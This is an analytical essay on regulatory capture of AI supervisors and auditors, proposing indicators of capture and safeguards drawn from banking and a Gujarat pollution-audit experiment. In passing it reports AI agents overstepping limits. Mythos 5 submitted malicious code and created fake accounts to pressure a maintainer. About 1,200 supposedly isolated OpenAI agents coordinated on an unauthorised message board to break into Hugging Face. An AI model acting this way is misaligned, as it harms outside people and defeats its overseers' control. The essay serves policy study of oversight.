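The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given access to Mythos 5.1 to American organisations similar to the UK AI Security Institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Then, on 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had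 tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. Anthropic declined to comment. Its launch announcement had said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

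On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). For some weeks, a foreign government had kept a British supervisor from seeing new models, and British officials had no legal means to insist on access. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model on the European market, so a similar request from Washington would have put a developer in conflict with European law.

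Some invented figures illustrate how much a supervisor's legal right to test matters to an outsider. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the supervisor is captured, and that a captured supervisor would publish nothing about a risky model 80 per cent of the time. An independent supervisor might publish nothing 10 per cent of the time if it has a legal right to test, but 50 per cent of the time if it depends on voluntary access, because it would often have nothing to report.

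| Supervisor | Chance of capture before the silence | Chance of capture after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Has a legal right to test | 20% | 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) ≈ 67% |
| Depends on voluntary access | 20% | 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.40) ≈ 29% |

A supervisor's silence is strong evidence of capture if it has powers, but weak evidence if it doesn't. A captured supervisor without powers can therefore always blame its silence on its lack of access.

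### What policy experts reported in 2024

Few researchers have studied the capture of AI policy directly. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts from government, research and civil society, most of them American. They did not approach anyone who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

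| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that rules would cost America its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a celebrated chief executive |
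| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for like-minded candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying work on technical standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Flooding an agency with comments |

The counts measure how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured, although many disliked how much influence the industry had. They worried mainly about weak or absent rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, as in Stigler's theory.

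None of them said that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. They worried more about status. One researcher said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and claim that "the builders" understand AI too well to fear it. A government tester who has never trained a large model might find that claim hard to rebut.

The study predates nearly everything that AI supervisors now do. When Wei and colleagues held the interviews, no general-purpose AI rules were in force in America, Britain or the EU, and the American testing centre was only a few months old. Most of the channels of capture it describes concern people who write laws, but some could also affect supervisors. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the company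 knows far more and can always produce another figure. Another interviewee said that government reviews of conflicts of interest were less rigorous for AI than for older industries because ethics officers did not know the companies or the jobs in them.

Newer work has not filled this gap. In the news articles that Birhane and colleagues examined, the most common categories of capture mechanism were influence over public debate and evasion of existing laws, neither of which describes a supervisor softening a finding. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, companies' better information and concentrated resources make capture more likely, and gives AI as a prime example. This fits the comparison with banks and medicines, but the argument is theoretical and adds no new cases.

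### Political pressure on the American centre

Much of the recent concern is about CAISSI, the American testing centre. According to a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

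The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to pause public reports on models while the government put the new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. The Associated Press learned of the staff's informal reporting to the White House from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there.

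Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The AP report does not describe any case in which the White House changed a finding.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. In June a spokeswoman, Liz Huston, had told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", and neither statement explained why the reports had stopped.

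All this is good evidence of political control but much weaker evidence of capture by industry. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, also helped make the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, asked developers to hold models back from Britain and refused to release the framework documents. Several of these steps restricted developers. OpenAI had called for a stronger testing centre a week before the Journal reported the pause. A developer may want a strong centre for selfish reasons, such as a government test that reassures customers, but OpenAI had not publicly asked for a weak one.

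Industry could still be influencing the politicians, which would also count as capture. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. The donations gave him an opportunity for influence, but they do not show that he used it to affect model testing. An investigator could check whether the White House has treated xAI's models the same as its rivals' models. The official who spoke to Politico said the policy covered every new frontier model, but the requests journalists have described concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

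### Evaluators with ties to developers

Because the government's centre is so small, much of the testing may fall to private evaluators. One of the best known is METR, which investigated how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of METR's lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

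METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and former lab employees are well suited to judging models. European drug regulators defended the overlap between advisers and evaluators on similar grounds.

These ties could give a developer influence, but nobody has shown that they softened a finding. METR's August report on the break-in was unflattering to OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

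Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays have a more direct conflict of interest. A developer that signed the White House accord can pick an auditor it expects to be lenient and replace one that turns out to be strict. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an auditor makes $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor 0.3 × 5 × $2 million = $3 million on average. If the auditor hides a problem and is later exposed, the damage to its reputation might cost it $20 million. Hiding the problem is then profitable if the chance of exposure is below 3/20, or 15 per cent. Secret audits are riskier than public ones because they make exposure less likely.

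The accord's auditors are too new to have a record. METR refuses money from labs, which removes the conflict of interest over fees, but it still needs a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model.

### Adverse findings from Britain

The best evidence against capture comes from the UK institute. In August 2026 its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its lab, according to The Next Web. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a report on one of these failures. During a test in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

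The institute relied on Anthropic's goodwill for access to future models, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's tests a month earlier. A supervisor that wanted above all to keep the company happy would probably not have published this report. But the report was not entirely bad for Anthropic, since it also found that newer Claude models attacked less, and Anthropic itself called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

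The institute also had its own reasons to publish. The incident happened in a test that the institute ran with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off, and it affected somebody outside the lab. The institute said that no harm resulted, but keeping the incident quiet would have been difficult and damaging. Mythos 5 was also already in use, so the report did not delay a launch. Publishing an adverse finding just before a release, when the institute could have kept it private, would be stronger evidence of independence.

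## Which observable signs would tell capture from good cooperation?

The UK institute's October report gave outsiders some evidence of its independence. Supervisors who publish few adverse findings are much harder to judge. The number of findings falls when a developer learns through dialogue what its supervisor worries about and fixes problems before anyone writes them up, but it also falls when a captured supervisor's staff stop writing problems up.

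### Why a clean record proves little

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose a sound supervisor makes a serious finding in 30 per cent of its reviews and a captured one in only 10 per cent. An outsider starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that the supervisor is captured, and then sees six reviews in a row without a serious finding. A sound supervisor would produce that run with probability 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118, and a captured one with probability 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531. The outsider's suspicion rises to

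0.2 × 0.531 / (0.2 × 0.531 + 0.8 × 0.118) ≈ 53%

Now suppose the developer has improved, so that a sound supervisor would also find serious problems in only 10 per cent of reviews. The two probabilities are then equal, and the suspicion stays at 20 per cent. A captured supervisor might report even fewer problems at an improved developer. If it reported serious problems in only 3 per cent of reviews, the suspicion would rise to 28 per cent, still well below 53 per cent.

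Nobody knows the real rates of serious findings, which depend on what a supervisor counts as serious. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities when it tested how well GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent resisted biological misuse. If every such flaw counts, a sound supervisor will find something in nearly every review, so even one clean review is odd. But six clean reviews may be normal if only flaws that should delay a release count.

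A better sign of capture is one that an improving developer would not produce. Improvement can explain a drop in findings, but not why officials stopped taking notes of their calls or why a second team found faults that the first team passed over. The strength of a sign is the ratio of how often it appears under captured supervisors to how often it appears under sound ones. A ratio of 3 triples the odds of capture, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

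### What others have proposed

In the ProMarket essay, Carpenter wrote that society has failed to agree on the "red flags" of capture. Carpenter suggested there that an executive order could set criteria for a capture "index", but did not say what the index would contain.

Another ProMarket article proposed a "screaming test". Rules that protect consumers should hurt the industry a little, so if companies do not protest, the rules are probably ineffective or even help the companies. Outsiders can easily observe protest, but the test works poorly for cooperative supervision, because a developer that cooperates with a sound supervisor may not protest either. A developer could also complain loudly about a supervisor it has already captured.

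*Regulatory capture* (Pink, 2023) offers regulators a five-stage scale: collaborative, conflicted, compromised, captured and corrupted. Australian regulators used it in a workshop to look for early warning signs, and they named complacency as a main cause of sliding from one stage to the next. The scale helps staff talk about their own experience, but it has no indicators that an inspector could count.

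The 12 indicators below are untested. Their formulas are new, as is the proposed rule for opening an inquiry, but some of the ideas behind the indicators are older. Most of the process indicators draw on GAO's audits of bank supervisors, and the comparison of two supervisors adapts the study of state and federal bank examiners.

### Exposure: how easily could a developer gain influence?

Exposure indicators measure opportunity. In the formulas, X is the developer under review.

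| Indicator | Formula | Data needed | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job moves | Reviewers of X who came from X, or left for it, within two years ÷ all reviewers of X | Staff records, exit questionnaires, online CVs | The supervisor; outsiders in part |
| Overlap of advisers and assessors | Reviews of X led by someone who had advised X on the same model ÷ all reviews of X | Names on advice and on reviews | The supervisor; outsiders if it publishes names |
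| Developer's share in choosing tests | Tests that X proposed or substituted for others ÷ all tests in the review | A test plan that records who proposed each test | The supervisor and X |

Outsiders can already see some job moves. The paper on California's SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote lists 18 writers and advisers. Two have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the state's emergency office, which receives developers' incident reports. Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's foundation, worked at OpenAI before joining the American testing centre in its early days, according to Lawfare.

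Supervisors may hire from AI developers simply because they need people who understand the technology. The UK institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which helped it win the companies' trust, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. If the formula counted every past employer, not just those from the last two years, it would flag nearly everyone with relevant experience.

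Evidence from banking suggests that a supervisor's move to industry is a weak sign of capture. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, reviews the work papers of staff who leave for a bank they recently examined. GAO found that one of 16 such reviews between 2015 and 2017 noted a possible ethics violation. Of 86 people who left for banks or their parent companies in those years, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from bank officials.

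A developer could avoid the count by arranging a job at a law firm, a consultancy or a foundation it funds. One study cited in GAO's audit of the FDIC found that American patent examiners granted weaker patents to clients of law firms in the regions where the examiners later went to work. The count should therefore include jobs at these intermediaries.

Overlap between advisers and assessors is simpler to measure. In Europe, it affected about a tenth of drug evaluations in 2017 and 2018, and a shortage of experts explains much of it. A supervisor could hide the overlap by giving advice over the phone or having a colleague sign the review. Evidence for this indicator is limited because the European inquiry did not test whether overlap had changed a decision.

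Developers strongly influence testing even when they propose nothing, because they decide who gets access to a model and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. Testing many variants and picking the best scorer can also improve a result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Meta privately tested 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. It also cites simulations in which trying 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

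A developer may suggest a test because it knows where its model is weak, so the results matter as well as the share of tests the developer chose. If a model passes nine of the ten tests its developer chose and four of the ten the supervisor chose, the developer's choices probably made the model look better than it is. A developer could also game the indicator by refusing the access that an awkward test requires, so that the supervisor never lists the test. Inspectors should count these refusals too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that developers explain any refusal to evaluators who work inside the company. If developers did so in writing, inspectors could count the refusals from those records.

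Some of the exposure data on private evaluators may become public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and notes that AEF-1, a new standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence.

### Process: how did the supervisor reach its conclusion?

Process indicators are closer to the conduct itself, but outsiders can see very little of it.

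| Indicator | Formula | Data needed | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded contacts | Contacts missing from the supervisor's file ÷ all contacts in either side's records | Both sides' calendars, emails and call logs | An inspector with access to both |
| Softened findings | Draft findings dropped or weakened with no new evidence on file ÷ all draft findings | Every draft, with dates and reasons | An inspector |
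| Time to closure | Median days from a finding to a confirmed fix | A dated log of findings | The supervisor; outsiders if it publishes the log |
| Escalation | Overdue findings that the supervisor escalated ÷ all overdue findings | The same log, with deadlines | The same |
| Findings closed on the developer's word | Findings closed without a new test or inspection ÷ all closed findings | The log and the results of retests | An inspector |
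| Dissent overruled | Written objections overruled without written reasons ÷ all written objections | Objections and replies | An inspector; the staff involved |
| Reviews left unpublished | Reviews still unpublished six months after release ÷ all finished reviews | A dated list of reviews | Anyone, if the list is public |

Time to closure and escalation are two halves of one indicator, since a supervisor can close a finding, escalate it or let it drift.

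**Unrecorded contacts.** Congressional investigators uncovered the FDA's unrecorded contacts with Biogen by comparing both sides' records. The same comparison can be used to estimate how many contacts neither side recorded. Suppose the supervisor's file shows 40 contacts, the developer's records show 80, and 32 appear in both, making 88 in all. If every contact had the same chance of appearing in each list, the total would be about 40 × 80 / 32 = 100, so about 12 would be missing from both. The real number is probably higher, because formal meetings tend to appear in both lists and corridor chats in neither.

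Missing records of meetings often have an innocent explanation. Of 69 OCC staff GAO interviewed, 67 said they regularly met bank officials during examinations, yet the three sets of work papers GAO read contained no minutes. The OCC regarded such conversations as part of understanding a bank, with no bearing on capture. Some staff added that bank officials occasionally bypassed them and went to senior managers, who might not tell the team, so a log that covers only junior staff will miss the contacts that matter most. A developer and an official can also avoid the log by meeting outside work, for instance over dinner.

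**Softened findings.** In two of those three OCC examinations, staff had proposed formal findings that never reached the bank. One set of papers noted that the bank had begun to deal with the problem and that another regulator planned to look at it, but did not explain why the finding was dropped. The final letter in one examination was the ninth draft, and the OCC had deleted the earlier ones. According to GAO's follow-up, the OCC's template has required examiners since 2022 to record why they left out a proposed finding, so at least one regulator now collects much of the data this indicator needs.

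Because supervisors share drafts to let companies correct mistakes, the formula counts only changes made without new evidence. The easiest way to evade it is to settle matters before anyone writes a draft. Almost half the OCC staff described an informal meeting with the bank before the official closing one, and six said that what they learned there could change their findings. An official can also replace a finding with an informal recommendation. The OCC does not track these and has refused GAO's request to do so. Some bankers earn bonuses for avoiding formal findings, so they have a motive to ask for informal recommendations instead.

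A review can also be too lenient by leaving a subject out, so an inspector should compare the report with the original plan. In eight examinations of small banks, GAO found that the FDIC's plans listed 48 high-risk areas and its reports covered 41. One report omitted three planned areas, all related to market risk, while the bank's market risk rating rose to the best grade. FDIC officials said that reports focus on problems, so the examiners may have reviewed the omitted areas and found none.

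**Time to closure and escalation.** Bank regulators already log their concerns, and GAO has studied trends in those logs since 2012. Both short and long times are ambiguous. Findings can close quickly because cooperation is good, as when OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day, or because a soft supervisor accepts poor fixes. Long times can mean that a problem is hard, or that the delay comes mainly from caution and policy, as at Silicon Valley Bank.

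The median has to include findings that are still open, counted at their current age, or a supervisor could improve its figures by never closing the difficult ones. Generous deadlines would also make the escalation rate look better. A supervisor without legal powers can still escalate by writing to the developer's board or by publishing. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports, at least quarterly, that list recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. Outsiders could use these lists to calculate part of this indicator.

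Closing findings on the developer's word can be a sign of capture. GAO reviewed five serious findings that the FDIC had marked as resolved. Records in the tracking system did not adequately show how the bank had resolved any of them, and in two cases the bank had only described what it planned to do. The FDIC later produced more detail on the other three from a different system. Trusting the company can be sensible when the problem is minor or the company has a good record. It can also be official policy, since the Federal Reserve now tells examiners that they should usually rely on a bank's own auditors.

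AI supervisors have less excuse than bank examiners for not checking that a fix worked, because they can often run the same attack again. But a retest can be a formality if it only repeats the original prompt, since a developer might block that prompt and leave a slightly different one working. A proper retest has to include variations.

**Dissent overruled.** The main evidence for this indicator is the firing of Carmen Segarra and the late arrival of the FDA statisticians' objections. Managers have to settle disagreements and are sometimes right, so the formula counts only decisions without written reasons. It helps to compare how often managers overrule strict staff on each developer. Managers can easily game the indicator by intimidation, because staff who expect to lose, or to suffer for objecting, stop putting objections in writing. An inspector should therefore read a zero alongside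 an anonymous staff survey like the Federal Reserve's.

**The number of reviews left unpublished** is the only process indicator that the public could follow on its own, but politics can distort it completely, as the American centre's pause in publishing shows. Security can also be a legitimate reason to withhold a review, so an inspector who can read everything should check whether the unpublished reviews are more critical than the published ones. A supervisor could evade the count by never formally finishing a review or by publishing a bland summary.

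Silence from supervisors would be easier to interpret if they could report that a developer had not given them enough information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends letting private evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. If government testers also reported this finding, outsiders could distinguish a review that never took place from one that officials kept private.

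### Outcome: was the verdict right?

An outcome indicator compares the supervisor's verdict with another judgement of the same model or with what happened later.

| Indicator | Formula | Data needed | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict gap between supervisors A and B | Average of (A's grade − B's grade) for X, minus the same average for other developers | Separate verdicts on the same models, on one scale | Both supervisors; outsiders if they publish |
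| Blind re-review | (Files a second team judged more harshly − files it judged more leniently) ÷ all files re-reviewed | Complete files from a random sample | An inspector and the second team |
| Missed incidents | Approved models with an incident the review should have caught ÷ all approved models | Incident reports and the scope of each review | The supervisor; outsiders in part |

The verdict gap uses the same logic as the bank rotation study. If two supervisors test the same model, differences between models cannot explain why their verdicts differ. The British and American centres have both had access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so there is material for this comparison.

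So far they have rarely used it in a way that allows a comparison. The Americans looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, while the British tested its biological safeguards. In July 2026 UK AISI and the American centre jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reached one verdict. Working jointly pooled their expertise but left no separate verdicts to compare. For this indicator, each supervisor would need the same version of the model and the same access, and would have to write down its verdict before seeing the other's.

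The two centres would probably differ even if both were sound. They do not use standard methods, and OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about this, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The formula allows for it by subtracting the usual gap. Suppose both grade models from 1 (no concern) to 5 (grave concern). For developer X, supervisor A averages 2.0 and supervisor B averages 3.0. For all other developers, A averages 2.8 and B averages 3.0. The indicator is

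(2.0 − 3.0) − (2.8 − 3.0) = −0.8

so A is 0.8 of a grade gentler with X than its general leniency would explain. A may have a good reason, such as classified knowledge about a threat that X's model handles well.

All four shared developers are American, so the subtraction would cancel out any general leniency the American centre showed toward American companies. Including foreign models such as Kimi K3 would help to reveal such leniency. The comparison also fails if developers have captured both supervisors to the same degree, or if the supervisors agree on their grades in advance. A developer can distort the comparison by giving the stricter supervisor less access.

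A blind re-review needs only one supervisor. An inspector draws a random sample of finished reviews, removes the developer's name and the original verdict, and gives the evidence to a second team. The blinding is imperfect because there are so few frontier models that experienced testers will often recognise the one they are reviewing. The second team may also be harsher because attack methods have improved since the first review, so it should judge only by what people knew at the time. The re-review could miss awkward results that captured staff kept out of the file. Old files may also be gone. For example, the FDIC generally deletes the supporting papers for satisfactory banks after one examination cycle.

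It is hard to decide which missed incidents a review should have caught. A workable test is whether the danger fell within the scope of the review and independent experts think a competent team with the same time and access would have found it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, so the incident would probably not count against a supervisor that had tested only finished products. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluators have tested models only through external interfaces, which reveal little about a company's internal controls.

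*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety incidents, near misses and the results of risk assessments before and after release. Near misses would be especially useful because they are more common than disasters. California's law already requires reports of critical incidents. A supervisor could game the indicator by narrowing the scope of its reviews until nothing falls inside it, and a developer could under-report. The best evidence for this indicator comes from banking, where companies that received unexpectedly lenient grades later had more bad loans.

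### What small numbers allow

Measuring a gap as small as the one between state and federal bank examiners would take decades of model releases. A simpler test is to count only which way the supervisors disagree. If two supervisors are equally strict, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Five disagreements would then all go the same way by chance about 6 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), and six about 3 per cent. Researchers usually want that probability below 5 per cent, so they would need six. If the supervisors disagree on a third of models, that takes 18 models, or four and a half years for a developer that releases four a year. By then most of the staff may have changed.

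Large effects of capture are visible sooner. Suppose a supervisor approves 20 models a year. If a sound supervisor misses something important in 5 per cent of models and a captured one in 15 per cent, the sound supervisor would have three or more misses in about 8 per cent of years and the captured one in about 60 per cent. Three misses in a year would be good reason to look closer, though an unskilled supervisor might do as badly as a captured one.

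Small numbers also make it possible to check a large share of the work, which GAO could not do at the FDIC. If an AI supervisor finishes 20 reviews a year, an inspector could re-review ten of them. If capture had distorted four of the 20, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. If it had distorted only one, the sample would include it 50 per cent of the time. Reading files closely is therefore likely to reveal more about AI supervision than comparing averages.

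### When the signs justify an inquiry

An inquiry here means that somebody independent of the supervisor, such as an inspector general or a national audit office, reads the full record and interviews staff. It is not an accusation. An inquiry should open when two conditions hold:

- Signs from at least two of the three groups concern the same developer.
- The supervisor has had a chance to explain them, and its records do not support the explanation.

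An example with invented ratios shows why one group of signs is not enough. Suppose an exposure sign is 1.5 times as common under captured supervisors as under sound ones, and a process or outcome sign is three times as common. The outsider again starts with a 20 per cent probability of capture.

| Signs present | Odds multiplied by | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | 1.5 | 27% |
| Process only, or outcome only | 3 | 43% |
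| Exposure and process | 4.5 | 53% |
| Process and outcome | 9 | 69% |
| All three | 13.5 | 77% |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent, which they often are not. An understaffed office may both forget to take notes and miss dangers, so the 69 per cent figure is probably too high. Signs from the same group are even more likely to share a cause, so the rule counts each group only once.

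The rule also limits false alarms. Suppose each of the 12 indicators has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a given developer in a given year. With five developers, an inspector who reacted to every sign would open about 2.3 needless inquiries a year. Requiring signs from two groups would cut that to about 0.4 a year, and the supervisor's explanations could reduce it further.

Some signs are serious enough on their own that the rule should not apply. An inquiry should start at once if an official negotiates for a job with a developer while reviewing its model, or if anyone destroys records that the supervisor had a duty to keep.

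In the OCC's reviews of departing examiners, a colleague repeats the review if the first reviewer reaches an unfavourable conclusion. Managers consider a referral to the Treasury's inspector general only if the two agree. An AI inquiry could likewise have two people read the same file separately before anyone draws a conclusion about an individual.

The pattern of signs suggests which explanation to test first. If the second team is harsher than the supervisor on every developer, lack of skill or a lower standard is more likely than capture by one company. If it is harsher on only one developer, and the file on that developer has missing notes or weakened drafts, capture becomes the leading explanation. If leniency towards all developers began when a new minister or president took office, investigators should start with political pressure. To establish capture, they would still need evidence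 that the developer caused the shift, as Carpenter and Moss's standard requires.

Once supervisors and developers know the formulas, they will adapt to them. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* likewise argues that the more predictable company reporting is, the easier it is to satisfy on paper. An inspector can publish the definitions but should choose the files at random, without notice, and sometimes ask for records that no formula mentions.

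## Which safeguards limit capture without ending the dialogue?

An inquiry starts only when something already looks wrong, and by then a developer may have had a soft supervisor for years. Safeguards are a way to make that less likely from the start. Wills lists eight in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, and bank supervisors have tried several of them:

- Move supervisors to a different company at least every five years.
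- Do more of the work away from the company's offices.
- Make supervisors wait several years before they take a job with a company they supervised.
- Carry out more horizontal reviews.
- Give several agencies overlapping responsibility for the same companies.
- Have other organisations review the supervisors' work.
- Hire people with different intellectual backgrounds.
- Appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view.

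The bank and drug cases suggest five more safeguards: separation of advisers from assessors, logs of contacts, reviews of departing officials' work papers, publication after a release, and an outside body with access to the files.

Most of the evidence on these safeguards is indirect. The one strong experiment concerns private auditors, who are also tempted to please the company they are judging.

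### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution board. Under the scheme's safeguards, the board was to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off dishonest firms, and no firm was allowed to audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost a typical textile plant about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

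Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The experiment ran for two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
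- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

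The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with nearly all of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The board usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so these plants risked the most if auditors reported honestly. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

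The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, plants would choose lenient auditors, so auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped too.

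Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade if the colleges began to collude with auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

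### What Gujarat suggests for AI auditors

The developers that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal rules because developers would also hire their own auditors under it. Fathom has a stake in the argument, since it promotes a rival scheme of licensed verifiers.

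California has moved towards licensing AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that the governor signed in September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and from 2029 AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from carrying out certain AI audits. For New York, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* recommends accrediting assessors, because a developer that pays an assessor and decides whether to rehire it has leverage over the findings.

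Accreditation may keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they filed false reports. Under several licensing proposals, developers would usually still choose and pay the verifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money if they misjudge a developer. That could work for losses an insurer can estimate and pay, but a catastrophe might exceed any insurer's capital.

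A proposal by ARI, an American policy group, is closer to the Gujarat experiment. Developers would choose accredited verifiers for some audits, and the government would assign them for others. The accord's six companies could go further without waiting for Congress by paying into a common pool and letting a public body draw each company's auditor at random from an approved list. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they certainly would at a frontier developer. A second team would then repeat a random fifth of the tests.

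In the earlier invented example, an auditor gained by hiding a problem if the chance of exposure was below 15 per cent, because an honest report might lose it the developer's business. If the developer no longer decides whether to renew the contract, most of that risk disappears. If the developer still decides but a second team repeats a fifth of the tests, the chance of exposure rises to about 20 per cent, provided that the repeat test always reveals the problem. In this example, either change would make the auditor better off reporting honestly.

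The effect is likely to be smaller in AI for three reasons. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same chimney again, but repeating a test of an AI model shows only whether the auditor ran it honestly, and it may have been the wrong test. More than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, while a developer would have a good idea of whom to court if its evaluator were drawn at random from only three or four. And the pollution board could shut a plant down, whereas the accord has no penalties, so an honest report might change nothing.

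A pool could also pay for computing. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in free credits to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used an OpenAI model from the same family as the attackers to read more than 70,000 messages, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. With money from a pool, METR could have bought its own credits and checked the results with a rival company's model.

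### Rotation, distance and the next job

Rotating supervisors makes any one relationship less valuable and brings in people with no earlier approval to defend. The evidence for using rotation alone is weak. It was not enough in Gujarat, which limited auditors to three years at a plant, or at the New York Fed, whose staff still deferred to banks while it was moving examiners between them. Rotation can also do harm if the handover is poor, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank.

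The UK AI Security Institute is only three years old, so none of its staff would yet have reached Wills's five-year limit. A shorter, staggered term would suit the institute better. If a team of six replaced two people a year, each would stay for three years, and four people would always know the developer well.

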